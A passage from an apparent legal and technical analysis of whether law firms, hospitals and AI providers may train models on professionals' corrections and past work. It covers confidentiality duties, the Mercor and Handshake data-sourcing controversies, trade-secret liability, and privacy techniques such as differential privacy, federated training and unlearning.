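A provider can also exploit a secret without disclosing it. A model trained on the comment might start advising buyers to ask pump suppliers for proof of insurance and a record of seal failures. It would repeat nothing about Tarnbrook, so a test for memorised text would find nothing, but Tarnbrook would face better-prepared customers. A lawyer who used the comment this way could breach Rule 1.8(b) even without disclosing it.

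Yet lawyers are supposed to learn from their clients' affairs. A lawyer may use skill gained from one client's work to help the next client, but may not use the first client's secrets. English courts have tried most carefully to separate skill from secrets in disputes between companies and their former staff, where the leading case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986).

Faccenda sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. Its former sales manager, Fowler, set up a rival business, and several of Faccenda's employees joined him. Faccenda complained that they were using its sales information, including customers' names, delivery routes, usual orders and prices. The Court of Appeal ruled against Faccenda. Employees must keep such information confidential while they work for a firm, but after they leave, only trade secrets and equally confidential information remain protected. Former employees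 may use the rest as part of their own skill and experience.

To decide what counts as a trade secret, the court considered the nature of the job, the nature of the information, whether the employer had stressed its secrecy, and how easily the information could be separated from what the employee was free to use. It added that an employee breaks the duty of good faith by copying a customer list to use after leaving, or by deliberately memorising one. It left open whether a former employee who merely sells information should have the same freedom as one who uses it to earn a living.

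The court's leniency towards Fowler does not extend to client secrets. The court was protecting people who have to make a living with what they cannot help remembering, and neither a model nor a provider is in that position. A lawyer's duty to a former client is also stricter than a salesman's duty to a former employer. But the court's distinction between skill and secrets still applies, so "never leave an indemnity uncapped" counts as skill, while the limit of Tarnbrook's insurance is a secret.

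The lawyer knows which of her memories are confidential and can keep quiet about them. Training adjusts the same weights in a model to make both "third-party claims" and "£2 million" more probable, and does not by itself mark either as secret.

Repetition offers some protection, since a model should learn a lesson that recurs in edits for hundreds of clients more strongly than the details of one client's misfortune. But this holds only if no client dominates the data. If Tarnbrook were the firm's largest client, its £2 million cap might appear in hundreds of edits, and the model could learn the figure as if it were drafting advice.

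The court's test of separability suggests separating secrets from skill before training, when a person can still delete the sentence about Rotterdam and keep the advice on caps. After training, nobody can easily remove one without affecting the other, so a provider that wants to claim it took only skill has to separate the two in the data. Training a model to reproduce the whole comment is closer to learning the customer list by heart. And because the provider sells access to the result, it cannot assume that a court would treat it as generously as Fowler.

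### A model that nobody outside the firm can query

If the firm trains the model on its own computers and only its lawyers can use it, no outsider receives the comment or can query the model. The disclosure argument then fails, however much the model has memorised. If a provider trains or hosts the model for the firm, the provider does receive the comment. The firm then needs a contract that limits the provider to serving the firm, as well as whatever consent its professional rules require.

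Keeping outsiders away from a model prevents disclosure to them, but the firm could still misuse one client's secret to help another. For example, a colleague might act for a rival pump maker bidding for the same customer as Tarnbrook, and the model might suggest that the rival offer a ten-year guarantee on seals. That could be ordinary commercial advice, or the model could have learned from the Rotterdam comment that seals are Tarnbrook's weak point.

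### A correction that teaches only a general rule

Now suppose the provider receives only this sentence from the firm: "The cap should not exceed the supplier's insurance cover." The model could memorise it and repeat it word for word to Corvane without disclosing anything about Tarnbrook.

Corvane could combine the rule with its signed contract and guess that Tarnbrook has £2 million of cover. But it could make the same guess after reading a drafting textbook, and nobody would accuse the textbook's author of betraying Tarnbrook. The guess depends on a figure that Tarnbrook itself gave Corvane.

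A rule stated in general terms can still reveal a secret. One example is advice to exclude losses from seals fitted before a certain date. The firm therefore has to ask whether a lawyer who had never met Tarnbrook could have given the same advice.

If the law firm sends the provider the whole correction, it has told the provider about Rotterdam, even if the provider then extracts only the general rule. Mr Hale's tax preparer has less freedom than the law firm, because section 7216 restricts the use of his return as well as its disclosure. The preparer may need Mr Hale's consent even to extract a general rule about vans from the return to train a model.

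## Professionals paid to supply work from past jobs

The corrections to Tarnbrook's indemnity and Ms R.'s discharge note would reach a provider through software that the law firm or the hospital had chosen. AI companies also buy expertise from individual professionals, often through platforms that recruit contractors. The professional's former employer has no part in that arrangement, and neither do the professional's former clients or patients.

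### The market for expert work

Mercor is one of the largest of these platforms, and its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It says it pays its experts $4 million a day. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that these experts review AI-generated work, evaluate models' answers and demonstrate how they approach problems. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

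Much of this work doesn't have to involve anyone's secrets. A lawyer can grade a model's answer to an invented question without consulting old case files. But AI companies also want real work, most of which is unpublished. Garrett Lord, a co-founder of the rival platform Handshake, wrote on LinkedIn that his company was looking to buy codebases, internal databases and more. "The stuff that's not on the internet is what we need," he said, according to Law in Action's *How Stealing Does Look Like*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal report.

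### OpenAI and Handshake AI

In January 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from their current and past jobs. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the internal documents WIRED had seen. Each submission consisted of the request the contractor had received from a manager or colleague and the file the contractor had produced in response. OpenAI wanted the file itself, such as a Word document, a spreadsheet or a code repository, rather than a summary. It asked for complex work that had taken hours or days.

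One of the documents describes the purpose as measuring how well AI models perform the same tasks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes the files as training material too. If OpenAI only uses a file to test a model, the model's weights should not retain any of it, but the contractor has still given the file to outsiders who may read it.

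OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymise personal information, proprietary or confidential data, and "material nonpublic information" such as internal strategy. It pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for help. It also accepted invented examples if they realistically showed how someone would respond at work.

A lawyer could hardly follow these instructions with a real file, because the duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to the representation. A merger memo with everything confidential removed would contain little except headings and general law. The permission to invent an example is therefore much more useful to a lawyer than the scrubbing tool.

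Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that OpenAI was putting "a lot of trust in its contractors" to decide what was confidential, and was taking a great risk itself. The person who wrote a document may know best what is secret in it, but a junior lawyer may not know which facts the other side would recognise, and a contractor who wants to be paid has a reason to upload when in doubt. OpenAI had also considered acquiring data from businesses that had shut down, but decided against it because of concerns about fully removing personal information. Contractors working alone seem unlikely to remove it more reliably, even from one file at a time. According to Outlook Business, WIRED found it unclear what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake AI had in place.

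### Mercor's offers to buy old work

Mercor has also offered to pay for work from past jobs. Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company approached people in several industries about materials from previous jobs. For example, it asked visual effects artists for production scenes with camera and motion-tracking data. Some of those it contacted told the Journal they did not own the rights to such work.

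Mercor responded that it "does not buy intellectual property", although its messages included the phrase "looking to purchase". It may have meant that it pays for a copy of a file, not the rights to it. That distinction would not reassure a former employer, who objects to strangers having the file at all.

Mercor has also offered contractors $100 for their personal-finance documents and $100 for people's Google Maps histories. People can generally sell their own records, but these may also reveal a client's affairs. A lawyer's map history could show repeated visits to a company's head office in the weeks before a merger.

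Lord responded to worries about Handshake's purchases by saying, "We anonymize everything." Anonymising protects people, as well as companies whose secrets are harmless if nobody can trace them to their owner. It does much less to protect a codebase or a pricing formula, which is just as useful to a competitor who doesn't know whose it is.

### The breach and the lawsuits

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor's systems, reportedly through LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm suing Mercor, reports that the hackers took about four terabytes of data, including about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records, three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a suit on behalf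 of more than 40,000 people.

Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April. Bindley (2026) reports in *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* that Meta paused its work with Mercor and began investigating. Investors still backed the company after the breach. Malone reported in November that it had recently raised another $250 million.

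The most serious allegations about employers' secrets are in *Ananthula v. Mercor*, which contractors filed in a federal court in California on 21 April. One plaintiff, Thitipun Srinarmwong, alleges that Mercor's project managers and reviewers encouraged contractors to use real data from their firms, as long as they redacted the source or changed it slightly. When Srinarmwong wrote so as to protect confidential information, reviewers allegedly criticised the work as too short and vague. Another plaintiff, former Goldman Sachs employee David Bevvino-Berv, says he saw financial models and prompts that he suspected other contractors had taken from their employers.

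Mercor responded to the lawsuits by saying "We strongly dispute the speculative claims" and that it looked forward to presenting the facts in court. "Speculative" reasonably describes Bevvino-Berv's suspicion, since a realistic financial model could be invented. It describes Srinarmwong's account less well, because that account concerns what reviewers told a contractor directly, and the reviewers' written comments could confirm or disprove it.

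The case may never decide whether Mercor can lawfully receive such files. Hausfeld lists claims for poor data security, negligence and breaches of privacy and consumer law, on behalf of people whose own information was exposed. The companies whose data contractors allegedly reused are not among the plaintiffs. Mercor also prefers to keep at least some disputes out of court. Morse (2026) reports in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* that the company asked a Texas federal judge in June to send a different class action, about contractors' employment status, to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so its findings would do little to help a client learn what happened to its files.

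The suit also concerns Insightful, the software Mercor uses to monitor contractors. Bevvino-Berv alleges that it captured his use of his bank account, health-insurance portals and around 240 other applications, and that nobody clearly told him it would record anything beyond his Mercor work. Mercor now tells contractors that Insightful takes a small number of screenshots an hour while the timer is running, and doesn't access personal files unless they open them during that time. The complaint lists such screenshots among the data Mercor held when the hackers broke in.

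### A redacted merger memo

Suppose that Tarnbrook once considered buying a seal manufacturer, Osterby. A junior lawyer at Tarnbrook's firm wrote a memo on the negotiations. It recorded that Tarnbrook had offered £34 million but was willing to pay up to £40 million, and that Osterby's largest customer was about to leave. Osterby had disclosed the customer's plans under a confidentiality agreement. The talks failed and never became public.

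The lawyer has since left the firm and kept a copy of the memo. She replaces the companies' names with "Buyer" and "Target", removes the dates, and uploads the memo and the partner's original request to a platform.

She has probably breached her duty to Tarnbrook. Rule 1.9(c) still forbids her to reveal a former client's information, and Osterby's managers would recognise their own negotiations at once. They would learn that Tarnbrook had been willing to pay £6 million more, which would matter if the companies negotiated again. Her licensing body could discipline her even if Osterby never saw the memo. If she received $400 for it, Tarnbrook could claim the money under section 60 of the Restatement, because she did not earn it by practising law.

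Her former firm also has a complaint, because it probably owns the copyright in the memo, which she wrote as an employee, and her contract very likely required her to return or delete its documents when she left. Better redaction would not solve this problem. Abdullahi points out that sharing even a scrubbed document may breach a non-disclosure agreement with a former employer.

Osterby also has an interest in the memo, although it was never the lawyer's client. Tarnbrook promised to keep Osterby's information secret and let its lawyers see it only because they were also bound to keep it secret. Osterby could therefore accuse Tarnbrook of breaking that promise when the lawyer shares the memo, even though Tarnbrook never employed the lawyer and has never heard of the platform.

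### When the recipient is liable

Tarnbrook has no contract with the platform or the AI laboratory, but American trade-secret law does not require one. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company misappropriates a trade secret if it discloses or uses the secret without consent when it knows or has reason to know that the secret came through someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy. Acquiring the secret also counts as misappropriation if the company knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means, which include inducing a person to breach such a duty. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, a recipient's liability similarly depends on what it knew or ought to have known.

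Tarnbrook's top price would probably count as a trade secret as long as Tarnbrook might still bid for Osterby, but the memo's general advice on structuring a purchase would not. The main dispute would be over what the platform and the laboratory had reason to know.

They could point to the contractor's assurances. Mercor promises in its job listings, as copied by the website Katalysia, that the work "will not involve access to confidential or proprietary information" from any employer or client. Under Handshake AI's *Terms of Service*, people who submit information through its site affirm that it is "non-confidential for all purposes". OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential data. A company that gives clear instructions and receives a memo about "Buyer" and "Target" may honestly believe that the deal is invented or that the client has agreed.

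These assurances help the companies less than they might hope. The lawyer cannot give up Tarnbrook's rights by declaring its secret non-confidential, although a false declaration might let the platform sue her. A company that asks for actual files from people's jobs, together with the boss's request, should expect many of them to be confidential, as nearly every memo inside a law firm is. The instruction to remove secrets is evidence of care, but it also shows that the company foresaw the danger. If the company then checks nothing, a court could reasonably find that it had reason to know, particularly where the document is plainly a law firm's advice on an unannounced deal.

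The platform's position would be much worse if its reviewers behaved as Srinarmwong alleges. Asking a contractor to replace a vague answer with real data from her firm comes close to inducing a breach of duty. A laboratory that received the finished memo without knowing about the request would have a better defence than the platform.

In September 2025 Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor, alleging trade-secret theft. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while communicating with Mercor. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) adds the allegation that he shared them with Mercor. Any contact between them during the downloads bears on what Mercor knew. Files about Scale's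 customers would also be easy to trace to Scale, unlike a memo with the names removed.

Tarnbrook's main difficulty is finding out that its memo was used, because redacting the details that identify Tarnbrook also makes it hard for Tarnbrook to discover the memo. The American time limit of three years starts only when the owner discovers the misappropriation or should have discovered it, so Tarnbrook would not lose its claim just because the lawyer concealed what she did. Once Tarnbrook finds out, it should write to the platform and the laboratory immediately, because they could not claim ignorance about anything they did with the memo after that.

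Trade-secret law helps patients less, since Ms R.'s diagnosis is private but has no commercial value to her. If a doctor who had left the hospital uploaded her note, HIPAA's ordinary rules would probably not bind the platform, because it works for an AI company, not the hospital. HIPAA's criminal provisions can still apply to people who knowingly obtain identifiable records unlawfully. In Europe, the platform and the laboratory would each need their own legal basis under the GDPR.

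### A new memo from experience

The lawyer could instead write a new memo about a bakery chain buying a flour mill. She would still use what she learned at the firm, such as how a buyer can protect itself when the target is about to lose its largest customer. Under the distinction in *Faccenda*, that knowledge is part of her skill. OpenAI's programme would have accepted such a memo if it was realistic enough.

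An invented setting is not enough if the facts are real. If she had kept the £34 million offer, the £40 million limit and the departing customer, and only changed seals to flour, she would have produced the "slightly changed" data that Srinarmwong describes.

| What the lawyer supplies | Her duty to Tarnbrook | Her former firm's rights | Position of the platform and laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
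| The old memo without names | Probably breached, because Osterby would recognise the talks | She has copied its document | Liable if they had reason to know that she owed secrecy |
| The old memo with the industry changed | Breached if readers could still recognise the deal | She has still copied its document | Harder for Tarnbrook to prove, unless a reviewer asked for real data |
| A new memo with invented facts | Not breached | It has no claim to her general skill | They receive no secret |

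If she still works as a lawyer, she should also check whether her employer allows paid outside work and whether it claims the rights to what she writes. Mercor has contractors sign a standard agreement on confidentiality and inventions, and says it cannot remove or amend individual sections. Together with her employment contract, this agreement could give both Mercor and her employer a claim to the same memo.

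She should choose the invented facts for the lesson they teach and write without looking at the old memo. Rereading it would make copying more likely, and if she opened it while Mercor's timer was running, Insightful could screenshot the unredacted original.

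## Ways to learn from corrections without keeping the secret

The lawyer who writes a new memo about a bakery chain supplies her skill without revealing Tarnbrook's secrets. Law firms, hospitals and providers can try to get the same result from corrections they already hold, by changing either what goes into the training set or how the model learns from it.

### Keep the rule and discard the case

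In the simplest method, someone at the law firm reads the correction and writes down only its lesson, in general terms. A developer can then use the lesson as a scoring criterion. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, gives each criterion positive points if it describes something a good answer does and negative points if it describes a mistake. The table shows both corrections in that form, with invented scores.

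| | Indemnity | Discharge note |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A supplier's liability should have a cap no higher than its insurance cover. | Sulfonamides can set off attacks of acute porphyria. |
| Scoring criterion | Caps the supplier's liability at or below its insurance cover (+5) | Continues a sulfonamide in a patient with acute porphyria (−10) |
| Discarded | The companies' names, the £2 million, the insurer's decision and Rotterdam | Ms R.'s initial, age, job, town, admission date and wedding |

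The writer has to keep details of the case out of the criterion, but developers don't always do this. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) instructs the AI that writes its rubrics to use actual values from the patient's record, such as a creatinine level of 0.9 mg/dL. This makes grading easier because the grader only has to look for a number, but it puts part of the record in the criterion. A criterion such as "Caps liability at £2 million" would have the same problem.

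Grading with a criterion also requires a case for the model to answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria, 85% each applied to only one conversation, and the rest came from a shared list. A developer that discards Ms R.'s case therefore has to find or invent another patient with porphyria.

*MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, shows how doctors' corrections can improve a rubric. An AI drafts the rubric from a consultation and the original doctor's reply. Physicians point out missing criteria, wrong weights and unsafe advice, and the AI revises the rubric until they have no more objections. MedRealMM's rubrics stay attached to their cases, but a hospital could follow the same procedure and release only the criteria that make sense without the case.

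The developer loses the steps the lawyer took to reach the rule. A model trained on the criterion can learn that the cap must fit the insurance, but not how to find the insurance limit in a letter buried in a long file.

A general rule satisfies the lawyer's duty of confidentiality if no reader could identify the client or the situation from it, and it falls outside HIPAA and the GDPR if it identifies nobody. A general rule doesn't solve the problem with Mr Hale's tax return, because section 7216 restricts use as well as disclosure. The law firm or hospital should write the rule in-house, so that the AI provider never receives the correction. It could also hold each rule back until the same lesson has come up for several unrelated clients or patients, although this would delay or lose the rarest lessons.

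### Ask experts to invent the case

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote the rubrics, but the conversations were generated by AI and by people trying to make models fail. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the share of available points that the answer earns. OpenAI found that the grader agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

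Its successor, HealthBench Professional, by Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), uses conversations written by doctors, covering consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. This kind of testing is a good substitute for collecting real corrections because it finds the AI's mistakes without waiting for them to happen with a patient.

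At its launch, OpenAI's best system scored 59.0 on the test, while answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI made both the test and the system, so the scores are weak evidence about clinical practice. But they suggest that a doctor may now help a model more by saying what a good answer requires than by writing one.

Both versions of HealthBench are tests, but a developer could train a model on cases and criteria in the same form. The main drawbacks are that this takes experts' time and covers a narrower range of cases. Experts invent the problems that occur to them, while corrections from daily work also include mistakes nobody thought to look for.

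An invented case satisfies every duty in the earlier sections, as long as the expert really invents it. If a doctor writes about a swimming coach who fasted before her wedding and had an attack of porphyria, the doctor has only disguised Ms R. Invented cases are especially attractive in therapy, where separately kept session notes have extra legal protection. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a mental health test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

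### Keep each client's lessons apart

A firm that wants to train on the full correction can store what the model learns from it in a separate module. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a *mixture of experts*, a model with several modules and a router that chooses which of them process each piece of text. Each data owner trains a copy of a public module on its own computers, while the rest of the public model stays fixed. The owners then combine their modules without showing each other any data. In tests with seven datasets, the combined model did 41% better on average than the public model alone.

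Removing a module removes the data behind it from the model. A law firm that sets up an ethical wall years after training could therefore switch off Tarnbrook's module for lawyers on the other side of the wall, and a hospital that leaves a joint project could have its module removed.

FlexOlmo's modules were trained on large collections such as news and computer code, and 40 corrections for Tarnbrook would be far too few to train one. A firm would more likely train a small set of added weights for each client. Those weights could encode Tarnbrook's preferences, but no other client would benefit from them. This method therefore suits a firm's private tool much better than a provider's general product.

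A module can still memorise its data, so a hospital that shares its module with others risks revealing part of Ms R.'s record. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the training-data extraction rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo and 1.6% for an ordinary model.

*Federated learning* trains one shared model across several institutions, such as hospitals. Each institution trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. The process then repeats. Shi and colleagues note that few developers train language models this way, because constant synchronisation takes a lot of resources and the results are worse. The weight changes can also reveal something about the records. *Specialized federated learning using a mixture of experts* (2020) proposed that each institution use its most sensitive data only to train a local model that stays at the institution.

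Both methods mainly limit disclosure. They help a French law firm, because the French offence is revealing a secret, but they help less where the law also restricts how the information is used. For example, an American hospital that trains part of a vendor's general product on its own computers is still using Ms R.'s record for that product.

### Generate synthetic cases

A developer can also have an AI write the training cases, and the risk of a leak depends on what the AI is given. If it receives only the rule about sulfonamides and a request to invent a patient, it has no information about Ms R. to leak. If it rewrites her discharge note, it may change the names but keep the story. Another option is to train a generator on thousands of real notes and then sample new ones from it.

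*The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested what leaks from a trained generator by planting made-up records, called canaries, in its training data and looking for traces of them in the synthetic text. Four-token sequences from a canary appeared a median of zero times in that text, whether or not the generator had trained on the canary. But training on a canary slightly changed how often particular pairs of tokens appeared together, and an attacker could use those changes to infer that the canary had been in the data.

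*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, points out that an attacker can therefore detect a record without access to the generator. It adds that very unusual canaries leave less trace, because the generator is unlikely to write anything like them. That is somewhat reassuring about Rotterdam, but it also suggests that the generator may drop the unusual cases that teach the most.

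The developer can cheaply make as many synthetic cases as it likes, but their medical content is only as good as the generator's knowledge, so a doctor should check them. Cases written from a rule alone satisfy the same duties as the rule, but those from a generator trained on real notes don't, because the provider first had to obtain and use the notes.

### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy sets on each record's influence is an inequality. Let *M* be the training method, *D* the training set, and *D′* the same set with one record added or removed. *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would tell Corvane about Rotterdam. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D′* and *S*:

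P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Including one record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a tiny allowance δ. Suppose a model trained without the lawyer's comment would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the Rotterdam story. With ε = 1, training on the comment could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ.

The usual method limits each record's influence on the model and then hides it with random noise. At each step, the developer calculates how each record in a batch would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size down to that size. The developer then sums the changes, adds noise in proportion to the fixed size, and updates the model with the result.

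A smaller ε means stronger protection. The table shows the limit the guarantee places on an attacker who tests whether a record was in the training set and wrongly flags 1% of records that were not. It leaves out δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | Effectively 100% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful. But researchers often use an ε of 8, which on its own guarantees little privacy.

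### Protect the client, not the record

The definition protects whatever the developer counts as one record. Suppose Tarnbrook's lawyer leaves 40 traces while working on the supply contract, and the provider protects each of them at ε = 1. It doesn't matter which trace reveals Rotterdam, so the limit for the client has to cover removing all 40. Each removal can change the probability by up to a factor of e, which makes that limit e^40, or about 240 quadrillion. Since no probability can exceed 1, a limit that large gives the client no protection.

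To give Tarnbrook an overall ε of 1 under the same rule, the provider would have to protect each trace at ε = 0.025, which requires far more noise. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, note that tighter calculations exist for the usual training method, so the general limit of e^40 is not always the best available. They also test a more direct solution. At each training step, the developer samples several of one person's records, averages the changes from them and then limits the size of that average, so the person counts as one unit however many records they have.

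In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had two records and the sender with the most had 5,049. Protecting only individual records gives a weak guarantee to someone with that many, and a law firm's biggest client would have the same problem if the firm protected only individual traces. The right unit to protect is the client, across all its matters, for a law firm and the patient for a hospital. The noise then harms the model more, because a firm with 40,000 traces from 1,000 clients has to hide one client among 1,000 instead of one trace among 40,000.

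Even client-level protection can fail when a secret appears in more than one client's files. If Tarnbrook's insurer is also a client of the firm and its files mention the seal failures, removing Tarnbrook's data would leave the secret in the training set.

A model doesn't necessarily leak just because its privacy guarantee is too weak to rule leaks out. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) repeated email addresses and phone numbers up to 50 times in the data used to fine-tune four small models. Without protection, they recovered most of the details that appeared ten times from two of the models. With each record protected at ε = 5, they recovered none, even after 50 appearances, where the general limit is a factor of e^250, too large to guarantee anything. This is good evidence that the protection stops the attacks they tried,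 but only a meaningful guarantee would cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### What private training costs

Google's VaultGemma is the best-known language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no memorisation, though every other Gemma model they compared had memorised some text. But VaultGemma has only 1 billion parameters, and they judge it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without privacy.

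The guarantee also covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or documents. A long document may fill several sequences, and Google's training set could include the same document up to seven times. Private pre-training doesn't protect data that a developer adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, it revealed 46% of the details that appeared 50 times.

Private fine-tuning can also reduce a model's accuracy. In Noor and colleagues' tests, one model's accuracy on a reasoning task fell from 79% to 47%, while another's fell from 87% to 74%. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained this way also make up more false information. They fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI products and checked the claims it then made. After fine-tuning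 without privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. With privacy at ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly fewer than before fine-tuning. A private model had to see a fact several times before it learned it.

This is a serious drawback for medical corrections. A model that Ms R.'s record can barely affect will learn that sulfonamides are dangerous in porphyria only if corrections from other patients' cases show the same thing.

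Newer post-training methods lose less performance. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, applied differential privacy to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At ε = 8, a small model kept 85–90% of the usual improvement on two maths tests, but only 45% on a common-sense test. Zhao and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers a prompt, not a person, so a client with 40 prompts would have the problem described above.

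Private methods also exist for training on preferences. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training, but leaves protection for each user to future work. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only when training the reward model. The main model learns from the reward model's scores, so the privacy guarantee also covers the main model as long as it never trains directly on the private records.

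In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) learn people's preferences privately, have an AI answer public prompts, and use the learned preferences to pick the better and worse answers. The resulting synthetic preference pairs contain no private prompts or edits. This should work well for tone and layout, but probably less well for a rare fact about a drug.

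Gao and Yang also warn that many earlier methods protect only the prompt or only the choice between answers. Hiding which answer the lawyer preferred would not protect Tarnbrook, because the secret is in the text of the edit.

Differential privacy helps a provider show that its model is anonymous under the GDPR, and is the only method here that sets a mathematical limit on what later users can learn. It doesn't authorise the provider to receive the correction, so the lawyer still needs Tarnbrook's consent to send it.

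### Unlearning after consent is withdrawn

If Ms R. withdraws her consent after training, retraining the model without her record is the most reliable remedy. But it is expensive, and a provider with many patients might have to do it repeatedly. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model.

Unlearning undid most of the increase in correct names in one of Szep and colleagues' tests, but a provider can't yet rely on it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) says the field is in its early stages and has fundamental problems defining and measuring success. A model that no longer repeats Ms R.'s diagnosis may still contain it.

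Later changes to the model can bring back the unlearned information. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) cites "Unlearning isn't deletion", by Xu and colleagues, on whether unlearning can be reversed. *TULIP* (2026) cites work on how unlearning fails under quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, rounding could undo the change.

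Unlearning can draw attention to what it removes. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) cites research on detecting traces of unlearning in a model's outputs. Someone who downloaded the model both before and after Ms R.'s withdrawal could compare the two copies to look for what had changed.

A provider can reasonably use unlearning to reduce the harm from a record it should never have included. But it should not rely on unlearning to keep a promise that patients can withdraw at any time. A separate component that the provider can delete is a better basis for that promise. Differential privacy also makes withdrawal less urgent, because with a small ε for each patient, the model is already close to one trained without her.

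### The methods and the five points of exposure

The table shows whether each method keeps the secret from outsiders. It assumes the firm or hospital writes its own rules and does its own local training, and the provider does everything else. It covers only the reuse of a correction for training, because an outside drafting tool has already received the prompt and the edit.

| Method | Capture | Storage | Human review | Training | Later output |
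|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule or criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule is truly general |
| New case by an expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the facts are invented |
| Separate component | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the owner keeps the component | Yes, if only the owner can use it |
| Federated training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the changes sent back may reveal records | No, unless combined with differential privacy |
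| Synthetic cases from a rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule is truly general |
| Synthetic cases from real records | No | No | Only for people who see just the synthetic cases | Partly | Partly |
| Differential privacy for each client | No | No | No | Yes, within the limit set by ε and δ | Yes, within the same limit |
| Unlearning | No | No | No | No, because it comes afterwards | Partly, and perhaps not permanently |
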